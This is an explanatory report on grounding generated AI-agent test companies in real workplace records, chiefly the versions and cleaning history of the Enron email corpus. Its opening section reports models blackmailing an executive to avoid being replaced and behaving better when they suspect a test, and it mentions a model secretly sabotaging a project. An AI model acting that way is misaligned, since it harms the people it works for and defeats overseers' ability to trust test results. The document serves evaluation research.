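# Real Workplace Records as Realism References for Generated Test Environments

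## Why compare a generated company with a real one?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to read files, send messages and operate software on a person's behalf. Businesses now give them access to mailboxes, code and internal documents, and researchers want to know whether an agent would use that access against the people it works for. To find out, they run misalignment tests, in which they give an AI system the chance to act against the intentions of its developers or users and record what it does.

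Running such a test inside a working business would put real people at risk, so researchers usually place the agent in a generated environment. This is an invented business with made-up staff, emails, files and software tools, and a language model often writes much of the text. Some researchers also use records from real organisations as a realism reference, either to build the environment or to judge how lifelike it is. The usual choice is the Enron corpus, about 500,000 emails from roughly 150 employees of the collapsed American energy company.

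### A test in an invented company

The best-known misalignment test of this type comes from Anthropic, which ran it on its own Claude models. Fortune (2025) reported the results in June. In the first demonstration, a Claude model controlled a computer desktop and processed the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. It played "Alex", an email agent with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model learned from one email thread that the company would replace Alex that same day with a system that had a more global focus, and from another that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. A few minutes before the replacement was due, the model wrote to Johnson and hinted that it knew about the affair.

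Operating a desktop is slow, so for the main experiments Anthropic gave the models the emails as structured text, along with some unrelated to the plot. It ran 16 models from several developers, 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, GPT-4o in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none until the researchers made a small addition to its prompt. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. The control is good evidence that the threat and the conflict caused the behaviour in this setting, but it does not show how often a real company would produce the same pressures.

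Anthropic had also designed the scenario to get a clear signal. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors shared his views, which left blackmail as the only option that would work. The researchers revised the prompts repeatedly to make two of their own models misbehave more often. They acknowledged that real deployments offer more alternatives. They also suspected that putting so many important facts side by side created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, where a model might use the affair simply because it was there. They published their code and asked others to "enhance its realism".

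Later results on the test make that request look more pressing. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score, with no blackmail. Yet in the system card for Haiku 4.5, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic had declined to publish full results on an expanded version of the same suite. The software developer Simon Willison quoted its reason: the model often wrote that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. The perfect score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether Haiku 4.5 behaved better or recognised a familiar scene.

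### What an artificial setting does to the result

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that it can bias a result either way, since a model may behave well because it detects a test or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Anthropic looked for this effect in the blackmail scenario by adding a prompt instruction that told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and a test 64.8% of the time. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. Anthropic concluded that more realistic scenarios might show higher rates of misbehaviour, although it stressed that a model's written reasoning may not reflect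 what drives its output. The groups also depended on the model's own statements, so whatever led it to call a scenario real may also have led it to blackmail. The pattern does not appear everywhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a project in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion of a test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not.

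A more direct approach is to change the agent's surroundings and measure again. In *ANCHOR* (2026), an automated auditor filled an agent's workplace with generated vendor emails, expense reports, personnel documents and meeting notes, and built internal applications that the agent could use. The overall score for harm and risk rose only from 82.1 to 85.9, but a component that measured how far the agent went beyond its explicit instructions rose from 29.6 to 55.2. The extra files and applications made the workplace look more real but also gave the agent more to act on, so the increase cannot be attributed to realism alone.

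Artificiality would matter even if no model ever noticed a test. A blackmail rate of 96% is a frequency over repeated runs of one scenario, and it depends on that scenario's details. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a version of the test in a public collection from the UK AI Security Institute, consists of a single scenario with many optional variants. Its maintainers re-ran some of Anthropic's conditions ten times each and obtained 30% instead of 65% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 60% instead of 80% for GPT-4.1. In a variant where the agent can leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 leaked them in all ten runs, compared with 57% originally. Ten runs is a small sample, but if the true rate were 57%, ten leaks in a row would occur only about four times in a thousand. Small differences in the set-up or scoring evidently change the rate.

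A researcher would need to know how often the situation arises in real businesses to turn such a figure into an estimate for them. An agent in an ordinary company might never find a compromising email on the day of its shutdown, and if it did, it could probably still write to someone else. Lynch and colleagues ask whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise in a real deployment. They treat this as separate from evaluation awareness, and also ask whether the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one. They acknowledge that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas and that the rates they report reflect a deliberate search for failures.

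Artificial tests still have value. Anthropic's main claim was that models from every major developer it tested can behave this way under enough pressure, and a test set in a contrived company can support that kind of claim. Realism matters more for claims about what a model will do, or how often.

### Two uses of real records

Real records can help in two ways. The first is grounding, which means taking content, structure or themes for a generated environment from real records. Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) did this for *EmailBench*, which measures whether agents can complete office tasks. They searched the Enron mail for recurring subjects, including energy trading, regulatory filings and a partnership with the firm Dynegy, and for the working relationships between senior staff. They then built a mailbox around a real Enron executive, Vince Kaminski, and filled it with 65 messages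 that use Enron's names and business but have invented text. *EmailBench* doesn't test whether agents misbehave, but builders of misalignment tests could construct a mailbox in the same way.

The second use of real records is as a statistical baseline. Researchers measure some quantity in the real records and compare it with the same quantity in the generated ones. For example, *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) reports that people sent more than 90% of their replies within a day, that the most likely reply time was two minutes, and that half of all replies were shorter than 43 words. If every reply in a generated company arrived after three hours and filled four neat paragraphs, each message might look genuine on its own, but the mailbox as a whole would be unlike the mail in that study.

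An environment can satisfy one standard and fail the other. EmailBench has authentic Enron themes, but a formula marks every third message as unread. No mailbox owner reads that way, and an agent that sorts the messages by number could in principle spot the pattern. *WinSyn* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) grew four simulated workplace projects from seed documents, short texts that a pipeline expands into a whole environment. Two of the seeds were real: posts from the engineering blog of the payments firm Stripe and the release notes of the code editor VS Code. The paper lists "statistical realism" among the properties of real business data, with word counts, sentence lengths and response times as examples, but states that its pipeline does not explicitly account for it.

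Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared simulated email networks with real ones in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* They based each agent on real email data, giving it a role, a professional profile and 32 days of actual message history. As the agents wrote to one another, they gradually stopped starting new conversations, and traffic collapsed. The simulation's reciprocity, the share of links between people that run in both directions, differed from the real value by 0.44. A crude baseline, made by randomly rewiring the real network, differed by 0.17. More history and richer profiles did not reliably help.

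Statistical information about timing did help. The researchers let a small share of the accounts replay real messages to keep conversations going, then fitted a model of when each person tends to send mail, in which every message briefly raises the chance of another. Compared with waking all agents on a fixed schedule, this cut the error in the weekend-to-weekday activity ratio from 0.55 to 0.05 and the error in reciprocity from 0.31 to 0.11.

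The opposite combination is just as possible. A firm that sells imaginary products to imaginary customers could have message lengths, reply times and quiet weekends that match a real company's almost exactly. *Agent-World* (2026) contains a mailbox that partly resembles this case. It holds 2,000 synthetic messages and comes with a large file of historical Enron mail to supply distribution statistics, though the messages may not follow them.

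### Resembling a corpus and representing workplaces

A researcher can measure whether a generated company resembles one collection of records, such as Enron's mail. But readers of a misalignment test usually care whether it resembles the workplaces where people deploy AI agents. No single corpus can settle that, because there are many such workplaces and they keep changing.

Miao and colleagues' data show how much depends on the choice of corpus. Besides Enron's email, they used that of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Reciprocity is nearly the same in the two collections, at 0.30 for Enron and 0.28 for the Task Force. But weekend activity is 7% of weekday activity in the Enron mail and 27% in the Task Force's, and the daily cycle of activity is about twice as strong at Enron. A generated organisation tuned to match Enron's weekends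 would therefore look wrong beside the Task Force, and vice versa. The Task Force is not a company, so this comparison may exaggerate the differences between ordinary businesses. It still shows that describing generated email as "like real email" is incomplete without naming the real collection.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) tests how well a system trained on Enron email copes with email in the style of another workplace, an operational facilities business. It calculates reference values from the Enron mail, such as average sentence length and lexical density (roughly, the share of words that carry content). The facilities emails were generated from templates, so the test can reveal a drop in performance between the two sets, but it cannot establish how much Enron differs from any real facilities operator.

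A corpus also differs from the workplace that produced it. Sutradhar and colleagues note that email threads persist while hallway conversations do not, and that a realistic dataset should show traces of those conversations in other documents. An agent that reads only email would miss the conversations in a real workplace too. But a real message assumes things that its sender and recipient settled in person, while a generated one often has no such conversation behind it.

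No AI agent read Enron's inboxes, and its staff wrote their mail more than twenty years before any of the systems discussed here existed, so evidence about where agents work has to come from other sources. Singh and colleagues chose their task topics partly from counts of what people had asked a working prototype of an Outlook email agent to do, but they caution that those counts do not show that their mix of tasks matches real use. The records of real agent sessions that Li and colleagues collected lean heavily towards coding. The scenarios of Lynch and colleagues include one agent in an AI laboratory's code and chat channels and another on the laptop of a start-up's founder.

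## What is in the Enron email corpus, and which version is in use?

Researchers use the name "Enron corpus" for several collections derived from one government release, ranging from under 100,000 messages to more than 1.2 million. The collections differ mainly because people copied and cleaned the mail in different ways, so a researcher's baseline statistics depend on which version they use.

### From a price investigation to a research corpus

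Enron, a Houston company that traded electricity and natural gas, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, after its accounting fraud came to light. Its emails became public through a separate inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate trade in power and gas in the US. The inquiry examined whether companies had manipulated energy prices in the western states. A contractor copied the mail at Enron's headquarters over two weeks in May 2002. The electronic records in the main case came to more than two terabytes, according to FERC's *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003).

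FERC gave companies until March 24, 2003, to specify personal information that it should withhold. One company did so, but Enron did not (FERC, 2004), and the emails went online on March 26. Enron soon asked a federal appeals court to order FERC to remove them temporarily, and FERC (2003) announced that it would take them offline until April 24 while it considered requests for permanent deletion. Enron listed 141,379 emails for removal, many of which contained social security numbers, credit card numbers or details of divorces. Waterman's (2006) MIT master's thesis, *Knowledge Discovery in Corporate Email*, reports that by September FERC had reviewed about 17,000 of these, decided that fewer than a third should be removed, and ordered the re-release of about 12,000.

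Computer scientists had little other real email to study. Most earlier experiments on sorting email automatically had used the mailboxes of one to five people, usually the experimenters themselves. MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the research institute SRI were then working on CALO, a US military-funded project to build a software assistant for office work. FERC had posted the Enron mail in a form that the project's researchers could not use, so they needed the raw files.

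Accounts differ on who bought those files. MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013) reports that Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought them from a government contractor for $10,000. Another widely repeated account is that Andrew McCallum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, bought a copy for the same price. Both may have bought one. Most researchers use the release distributed by Carnegie Mellon. The better evidence for who bought that copy is the notice on its distribution page, William Cohen's *Enron Email Dataset* (2015), which names Kaelbling. It also credits SRI staff, notably Melinda Gervasio, with fixing a number of faults in the data.

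Bryan Klimt and Yiming Yang of Carnegie Mellon presented the corpus to researchers in 2004 in a short conference paper, *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, and a longer one, *The Enron Corpus*. They were interested in how people file email, which shaped what they deleted. Later groups with other purposes deleted different things.

### Why the counts differ

The size of the original release is uncertain. Press reports gave 1.6 million emails, but the Wall Street Journal's figure also included other documents. When Waterman opened FERC's online database, it held 1,368,775 items, including duplicates and items with no message. FERC says the database contains 92% of Enron's staff emails, and Waterman links the missing 8% to the emails that Enron had asked FERC to withdraw.

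In 2004, Klimt and Yang counted 619,446 messages in the copy that Carnegie Mellon then distributed, from 158 custodians (the people or accounts whose mailboxes went into the corpus). Later descriptions of the university's release, including *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* (Berry, Browne and Signer, 2007), give 517,431 messages. Cohen mentions deletions at the request of employees but does not itemise them, so it is unclear how much of the drop of 102,015 they explain. Eight of the 158 custodian names were misspelt duplicates of others, according to EnronData.org's *CALO Enron Email Dataset*, which leaves 150. EnronData.org later merged more names for its own conversion of the mail, *EDO Enron Email PST Dataset*, which has 148 custodians.

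Duplicates account for much larger differences. Enron's email system kept extra copies of messages in folders it created automatically, such as "all documents", so one email could be in the sender's sent folder, the recipient's inbox and one or more of these folders. Waterman examined the first 100 emails that FERC's database returned for the word "blonde". Of these, 47 were distinct messages, 45 were copies of those and 8 were blank.

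Three groups set out to clean largely the same Enron mail and ended up with different totals. Klimt and Yang removed the automatic folders and kept 200,399 messages, about a third of what they started with. Researchers at the University of Southern California kept 252,759, and a group at Queen's University in Canada kept 289,695, which is 45% more than Klimt and Yang. Carnegie Mellon still distributes about half a million messages. MIT Technology Review describes the corpus as having shrunk to 200,000 messages by 2004, but that was only Klimt and Yang's working set.

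Removal requests can explain only a small part of the difference in size between the original Enron corpus and later versions. In *The Enron Corpus*, Noever (2020) used an updated version of the Southern California set, dropped messages without a date or sender, and kept 252,607, about 15% of the original 1.6 million. He attributes the gap to redaction and editing after legal action. But Enron asked FERC to withdraw fewer than 9% of the original messages, and FERC later restored some of those. Duplicates and the choice of which mailboxes to include must account for most of the rest.

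The versions also differ in whether they include attachments. The Carnegie Mellon release has none, but the second version from the Electronic Discovery Reference Model (EDRM), a project on handling electronic evidence in lawsuits, kept them. Intellekt's *Enron FERC email corpus in native PST* provides a copy of that EDRM version in PST, the mailbox format of Microsoft Outlook, with 1,226,178 messages and 453,832 attachments. The copy Intellekt started from had 1,227,193 messages and 492,979 attachments, a total of 1.72 million items, which may be why some descriptions of the EDRM version list "1.7 million messages".

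Intellekt removed 1,015 messages for privacy reasons, mostly because they contained home contact details. It also removed 39,147 attachments, but nearly nine in ten of those were removed because the software could not extract any text from them. Most were small images, media files, fonts or link wrappers.

Linguists can also use *The EnronSent Corpus* (Styler, 2011). Styler took 96,107 messages from the sent folders and removed as much machine-generated text as he could. He did not keep the names of senders and recipients or clear boundaries between messages.

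| Version | Messages | Custodians | Attachments | Suited to | Not suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's online database, as Waterman found it | 1,368,775 items | Not stated | Yes | Checking original addresses and folder locations | Message counts, unless the researcher removes copies first |
| Carnegie Mellon copy of 2004, as Klimt and Yang counted it | 619,446 raw; 200,399 cleaned | 158 | Not used | Studying how people file mail | Measuring total mail traffic |
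| Carnegie Mellon release of May 2015 | About 0.5 million | About 150 | None | Message text, folders, themes for grounding | Tasks that need documents; counts of mail to outsiders |
| University of Southern California database | 252,759 | 151 | None | Searching and counting with database tools | Seeing every folder in which a message sat |
| EDRM version 2 in PST, from Intellekt | 1,226,178 | 171 files, one or more per custodian | 453,832 | Rebuilding whole mailboxes with their documents | Message counts without a check for copies |
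| EnronSent, from Styler | 96,107 | Sent folders only | None | Word use and phrasing | Anything about who wrote to whom, or about single messages |

For grounding, the difference between the Carnegie Mellon and EDRM versions matters more than the number of messages. If a designer copies themes from the Carnegie Mellon mail, the messages will refer to contracts and price sheets that the release does not include, and the designer must invent them. The EDRM version supplies many of these documents, but it needs more cleaning and its history is uncertain. Intellekt could not establish which earlier republication its own source came from, or whether someone had already removed personal details from it.

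### What cleaning does to addresses, times and folders

To see what else changes between an original and a cleaned version, Waterman searched for the same 47 distinct emails in a database at the University of California, Berkeley, which builds on the Carnegie Mellon mail. She found all but one, so the cleaning had lost very little content. But the sender or recipient addresses differed in 12 of the 46 shared emails. In FERC's copy of one joke sent to six people, only one recipient had an Enron address, while in Berkeley's copy all six did.

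Across the sample, FERC's version showed 44 recipients inside Enron and 81 outside, while Berkeley's showed 87 inside and 36 outside. The share outside the company fell from 65% to 29%. A step in the CALO clean-up could have caused this. Cohen documents that the project rewrote invalid addresses in the form user@enron.com wherever possible, and used no_address@enron.com where a message named no recipient.

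The sample is small and consists mostly of jokes, which people may forward to friends outside work more often than they forward business mail. Berkeley's processing may also have contributed. But the direction of the error matters for misalignment tests, because some check whether an agent sends confidential material outside the company, and a designer might use Enron to estimate how unusual external messages are. Judging by Waterman's sample, cleaned mail would make external messages look rarer than they were.

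Time stamps can also differ between versions. FERC's database gives most times in Greenwich Mean Time and Berkeley's gives them in Pacific Time, while most of the staff worked in Houston, which is on Central Time. Waterman found an email stamped 2:01 a.m. on July 31, 2001 in one version and 7:01 p.m. on July 30 in the other, when it was just after 9 p.m. in Houston. In summer, emails Houston staff sent after 7 p.m. on a Friday are dated Saturday in Greenwich time, so a researcher who doesn't convert the times will overstate weekend work and shift the daily cycle. Miao and colleagues used both measures to compare simulated email networks with real ones.

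Removing duplicates also discards information about which folders held each message. Berkeley kept one copy of each email so that its analysis of social networks would not count one communication three times. But Waterman points out that a compliance officer would want to know whether the recipient of an obscene joke deleted it or filed it under "Evidence". Folders are similarly useful to someone building a mailbox for an AI agent, because they show what their owner thought worth keeping.

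### What the mailboxes hold

The Carnegie Mellon release covers 1999 to 2002. Waterman, citing the Southern California researchers, reports that the volume rises each year to 2001, the year Enron collapsed, and falls in 2002.

Cohen describes the mailbox owners as mostly senior management. Singh and colleagues built the EmailBench mailbox around one of them, Vince Kaminski, a managing director who ran a research group of about 50 people and repeatedly warned about practices he saw at Enron. Noever notes that Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executives, wrote few revealing emails, and counts fewer than 4,000 messages between the key figures in the scandal.

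Berry and colleagues give the best picture of the subjects. In 2006, two people read 4,936 emails from 2001 and sorted them into 32 topics, including the California energy crisis and the investigations that followed, Enron's power venture at Dabhol in India, its online trading system, competitors such as Dynegy, the company's downfall, and fantasy football. The project left out duplicates, very short emails, personnel memos and personal quips, so its categories describe the company's business better than they describe a custodian's everyday email.

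Personal mail is much easier to find than evidence of fraud. Waterman searched FERC's database for "doctor" and got more than 2,500 results, and 80% of the first 50 were personal, mostly appointments, jokes or offers of drugs. Her search for "books" produced over 12,000 results, but the first hundred were mainly news articles about the scandal and messages from people selling books. Anyone who wants an authentic thread of corporate wrongdoing would need more than a keyword search.

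The messages are spread very unevenly across custodians. In the Southern California version, most custodians had 1,000 to 5,000 messages and a small number had 5,000 to 10,000. Most had sent 500 or fewer, and only eight had sent more than 2,000. Klimt and Yang likewise describe a roughly exponential distribution, in which a few people hold a large share of the messages. Their average of 757 messages per custodian is hard to reconcile with their totals, since 200,399 messages divided by 158 custodians gives 1,268, so later studies should recompute the average.

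This skew affects any quantity measured on the corpus. An average over all messages mostly describes the heaviest users, while averaging each custodian's messages first, then averaging across custodians, weights all custodians equally. Both are valid, but they can differ widely. A generated company in which everyone sends a similar amount of mail will match neither well.

Most custodians sorted their mail into folders, though three had only one folder each. The number of messages in a mailbox set a rough upper limit on the number of folders, but some people with a lot of mail used few. Klimt and Yang trained software to predict where each person would file a message, and it performed similarly on mail from the Enron custodians and from five people at Carnegie Mellon. They took this as support for treating Enron's staff as typical email users. Five people at one institute are weak evidence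 for that, and the Enron custodians appeared to file in more varied ways than those five did.

Most conversations in the corpus are short. Klimt and Yang found that 61.63% of the messages in their cleaned set belonged to a thread of two or more emails. More than half of these threads had exactly two messages, and the mean length was 4.10. The largest thread was 1,124 nearly identical emails in Lay's deleted items demanding that he donate the money he had made from selling Enron shares, so it was a protest campaign or spam rather than a conversation.

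Very few messages in the Enron corpus record which message they answer, so Klimt and Yang grouped emails into threads by matching the words in the subject line and the set of addresses. Changing the subject or copying in a colleague therefore started a new thread. Klimt and Yang supposed that Enron's email software had never recorded the reply links. The clean-up of the corpus may also have contributed. EnronData.org notes that the CALO version lacks some headers and gives every message a new identifier, so any surviving reply link would point to an identifier that no longer exists.

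The attachments are the part of the corpus closest to the documents that office agents now handle. Felienne Hermans and Emerson Murphy-Hill recovered more than 15,000 spreadsheets from them and released these as a separate collection in 2015. Researchers who start from the Carnegie Mellon release can't benefit from the spreadsheets unless they match the files back to the emails.

### How much of a sent folder its owner wrote

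A message in a sent folder often contains other people's words, such as a quoted email or a forwarded article, and may end with an automatic signature. In *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, Dube (2025) trained software to detect when someone else was using a person's account, so he needed text that the person had certainly written. He chose Kaminski, whose sent folder holds 3,462 files.

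Dube started with the files numbered 1 to 600, of which four are missing, leaving 596. He removed the headers and quoted text by hand and discarded emails that only forwarded something without a comment. That left 369 usable messages, or 62%. The other 227 files contained nothing he could count as Kaminski's writing. Most of the usable messages were short and concerned day-to-day business, and none exceeded 5,120 characters.

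The 38% figure understates how much text a researcher would lose, because Dube also cut quoted passages from messages he kept. But it comes from one man's folder, and a research director may forward more articles and reports than a trader does, so it isn't a reliable estimate for the whole corpus. Dube took another 369 messages from a second, less prolific sender, and says the manual work kept him from adding more. Styler's automated cleaning covered every sent folder, but a program will miss some quoted passages that a person would recognise.

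Leaving quoted history in the Enron emails distorts comparisons of length. Suppose a language model writes each email in a generated company from scratch, with no quoted history below it. If a researcher compares those emails with raw Enron messages, the Enron staff will seem to have written longer emails than they did, because each reply may include several older emails. A designer who then made the generated emails longer would make them less like what people at Enron wrote.

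### What a study should state when it says "we used Enron"

Readers need most of the following details to reproduce or interpret an Enron result, and few take more than a sentence to report.

1. The release and its date. Cohen has withdrawn the Carnegie Mellon versions of March 2004, August 2009 and April 2011 and asks users to replace them with the version of May 7, 2015. Styler worked from a copy dated April 2006, which is not on Cohen's list. File size is a poor guide, since Cohen gives about 1.7 gigabytes for the 2015 file and the Academic Torrents copy of *Enron Email Dataset* is 443 megabytes. A file name with a checksum, a short code computed from the contents, is safer. The Library of Congress, in its record *Enron email dataset*, also lists a copy that it downloaded on January 23, 2019.

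2. The number of messages and custodians at the start and after every step of cleaning.

3. The rule for duplicates, including which folders the researchers left out. Two emails with the same text but different recipients may count as one message or two.

4. Whose mail the study used, and from which folders. Sent mail shows how people write. An inbox also contains newsletters, announcements and spam, which an agent would have to read past in a real mailbox.

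5. The treatment of quoted text, forwarded messages and signatures, whether a person or a program removed them, and how many messages disappeared as a result.

6. The treatment of addresses. A study of who writes to whom should report how it handled the placeholder no_address@enron.com, and whether it merged the several addresses that one person used. Noever found as many as seven for some key figures.

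7. The time zone, for any result about working hours, weekends or daily cycles.

8. The method for reconstructing threads, since the rule decides how long conversations appear to be.

9. Whether averages give equal weight to each message or to each custodian.

10. The presence or absence of attachments, and any further removal of personal details. Noever still found credit card numbers in a cleaned version of the corpus from 2016, so a study that shows the mail to a model or publishes extracts should report its own check.

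## What other real workplace records can researchers use?

The Enron corpus is mostly email, but an agent in a generated environment usually has access to more than email, such as chat channels, a calendar, a queue of support requests or a code repository. Designers need other sources as realism references for those.

Researchers can get real workplace records because an owner licensed them, a court or regulator made a company hand them over, someone leaked them, or the people involved worked in public. How the records became available largely determines what they contain. A lawsuit produces documents related to the dispute, for example, and a public project's records leave out whatever its members preferred to discuss in private.

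### Avocado, a licensed collection

The closest equivalent to Enron is the email of a defunct information technology company that researchers know only as "Avocado". The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language datasets, released it in February 2015. Oard, Webber and colleagues (2015) started from the Outlook mailbox files of 282 accounts to build the *Avocado Research Email Collection*. Their extraction software produced no output for three files, which left 279 accounts, nearly twice as many as Enron's.

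Outlook's files store mail, calendar entries and contact details, and the collection includes attachments. Each account has one file that lists all its items and records the folder structure, and the text of each item is in a separate file. A designer can therefore rebuild a whole mailbox, including its documents. Researchers can also use the calendar entries to answer questions that are hard to answer from Carnegie Mellon's Enron release, such as how much mail people exchange in the hours before a meeting.

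Most accounts belonged to employees, but others were shared, such as "Leads", or belonged to the system, such as "Conference Room Upper Canada". Oard and colleagues call all of them custodians, so a researcher who averages across custodians must decide whether to count a meeting room. A generated company that gives mailboxes only to named staff would lack the shared and system accounts that real offices have and that an agent would use to book rooms or sort sales enquiries.

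The Avocado collection's public catalogue entry gives neither the number of messages nor the dates they cover, so researchers cannot compare its size or age with Enron's before getting access. Access requires signing two licence agreements. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Avocado Collection End User Agreement* makes the mail available for linguistic research and technology development. One benefit of these restrictions is that the model under test is less likely to have been trained on Avocado's mail than on Enron's.

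### Archives that courts and regulators opened

The largest collections of internal business records come from lawsuits, and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hosts many of them in its Industry Documents Library. *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*, by the library's director, Tasker, puts the total at over 26 million documents. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), a paper on an AI research tool for these archives, gives about 150 million pages, which works out to slightly under six pages per document. By comparison, the EDRM version of the Enron mail has 1.2 million messages.

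More than half of the library's documents concern tobacco. US states sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s, and the 1998 settlement required the companies to make all their corporate documents from the lawsuit public, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The companies gave 40 million pages to the National Association of Attorneys General, which passed them on to UCSF, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. The archive opened in 2002 and now holds 14 million documents by the library's count, including department memos, letters from consumers, advertisements, newspaper clippings and reports.

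*Legacy Tobacco Documents Library*, a description written for history teachers when the archive was about half its present size, dates the papers from the 1930s to 2002, with most from the 1950s onwards. Much of the archive therefore predates office email and can't show how quickly people answer messages in Outlook. But its long time span is valuable for grounding. Enron's mail covers about three years, while the tobacco papers let a designer follow how one company handled an awkward research finding across decades and departments. A designer could draw on that to build an environment in which an agent comes across an old decision that still has consequences.

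The opioid records are closer to modern office work. UCSF and Johns Hopkins University run the UCSF-JHU Opioid Industry Documents Archive, which holds emails, presentations, sales reports, budgets, audit reports, and meeting agendas and minutes. The documents became public through settlements, government investigations and a lawsuit by two newspapers. Tasker puts the archive at more than 6 million documents at the end of 2025. Mallinckrodt, a maker of generic opioids, accounts for 1.4 million of them, according to UCSF's *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker* (2022). The papers of Endo, another manufacturer, will add about four million when that collection is complete.

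The opioid archive also covers more than one side of a business relationship. Its records come from manufacturers, wholesalers, distributors and pharmacies that traded with one another, whereas the Enron corpus contains other companies' words only where Enron's staff received or quoted them. The archive could help a designer whose agent deals with suppliers or customers decide how those contacts should write.

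The records of Juul Labs, which began selling e-cigarettes in 2015, are newer still. Tasker lists over two million documents from Juul's 2023 settlement with several states and nearly three million from a separate settlement with North Carolina. Many should be more than a decade newer than Enron's emails.

Document counts in these archives need the same caution as Enron's message counts. In what appears to be part of the Juul material, archivists at the UCSF Industry Documents Library found that 300,000 "documents" were the contents of 480 ZIP files, an average of 625 each. They reassembled the original files, which lowered the count without changing the content. Akselrad and Proctor also warn that researchers must sift through duplicates.

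#### Exhibits and testimony

The opioid archive also holds trial transcripts, depositions (sworn testimony taken before a trial), and the exhibits that each side presented in court. Lawyers picked the exhibits out of a much larger release to prove something, so a designer can use them to find authentic threads about wrongdoing, which keyword searches of Enron's mail rarely turn up. Because lawyers chose them this way, they are a poor sample of ordinary correspondence. A designer could take a scenario's central thread from the exhibits and the surrounding mail from the full release.

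Researchers can also use transcripts of testimony as a realism reference. Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, built a simulated witness on which junior lawyers can practise taking depositions. They drew 300 transcripts at random from 1,169 candidates in the federal opioid litigation and compared real testimony with testimony from their simulator. Lawyers who did not know which was which showed no systematic preference for either. This is encouraging, but the lawyers may still have been able to tell the two apart. Testimony is spoken under pressure, so it is a better guide to how a generated executive should answer hostile questions than to how that executive writes to colleagues.

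#### Scanned pages and careful authors

Many older documents exist only as scans, which software converts to text. Akselrad and Proctor note that the conversion makes errors, especially with carbon copies and handwritten notes. If a researcher measured spelling mistakes or vocabulary in such text, part of the result would come from these errors. Enron's emails were digital from the beginning, so they don't have this problem.

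The documents' writers may also have expected outsiders to read them. Akselrad and Proctor call these collections "adversarial archives" because companies disclosed them under duress or by court order. They use the term "eavescasting" for a memo written with possible discovery in a lawsuit in mind. They point out that statistical methods for sorting documents by topic cannot distinguish such a memo from an honest internal assessment.

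Eavescasting makes the archives less reliable as evidence of what a company believed, but it matters less for studying how people in a large company write, because staff at a firm that expects lawsuits do choose their words with care. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the compromising facts appear in the emails plainly enough for any model to find them. The tobacco and opioid papers could show a designer how real employees refer to something they would rather not put in writing. Akselrad and Proctor mention phrases such as "our friends" and "please destroy", which a search by subject would not pick out as important.

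#### Routine paperwork

Court and regulatory archives also supply business documents that contain almost no prose. *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (2023) tests software that reads invoices. Its developers took invoices from the UCSF library and from the Public Inspection Files, in which American broadcasters disclose the orders, invoices and contracts for political advertising. After removing broken files, duplicates and anything that did not look like an invoice, they had 6,680 hand-annotated documents and 932,467 unannotated ones. They also added 100,000 synthetic documents.

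Several other datasets for document-reading software come from the same library, including FUNSD and DocVQA. An office agent in a finance department would spend much of its time on such paperwork. A designer can copy the layout and level of detail of a real invoice without copying anyone's correspondence. But an invoice on its own doesn't show who approved it, who questioned it or how long the payment took.

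### Leaked records

Some papers in the tobacco archive were leaked. Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at UCSF, received internal Brown & Williamson documents from an anonymous sender in 1994 and gave them to the university's library. The company sued to have them removed. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, the court ruled in favour of the public's right to know, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal. Archivists have since catalogued the papers with the rest of the collection, so they have a stable source and a documented history.

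In late 2014, attackers copied internal files from the film studio Sony Pictures, and WikiLeaks put a searchable archive of the studio's emails and documents online in April 2015. The archive resembles the Enron corpus in that it consists of office email and the documents that went with it. It is more than ten years newer and comes from a different industry, so comparing the two could help show which features of the Enron mail are common to email in general and which are specific to an energy trader in 2001.

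The chat logs of Conti, a criminal group that extorted money by encrypting its victims' files, provide workplace chat, which the Enron corpus lacks. Someone published them in early 2022, after the group declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Conti had managers, paid salaries and recruited staff, so the logs show colleagues organising their work in short messages over a long period.

These chat logs are still an awkward reference for a designer of an English-speaking office. The messages are mostly in Russian, and translation removes the abbreviations and typing habits typical of chat. The members also used aliases and had reasons for secrecy that most employees don't have. Patterns that translation doesn't affect, such as working hours, the length of exchanges and the number of people each member writes to, are more likely to apply to ordinary offices, but only a comparison with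 a lawful company could confirm that.

No curator vouches that a leak is complete, and outsiders can't tell what the leaker left out or changed. FERC's release of the Enron mail has gaps too, but FERC and Enron left a public record of what they withheld and why.

### Open-source projects and public mailing lists

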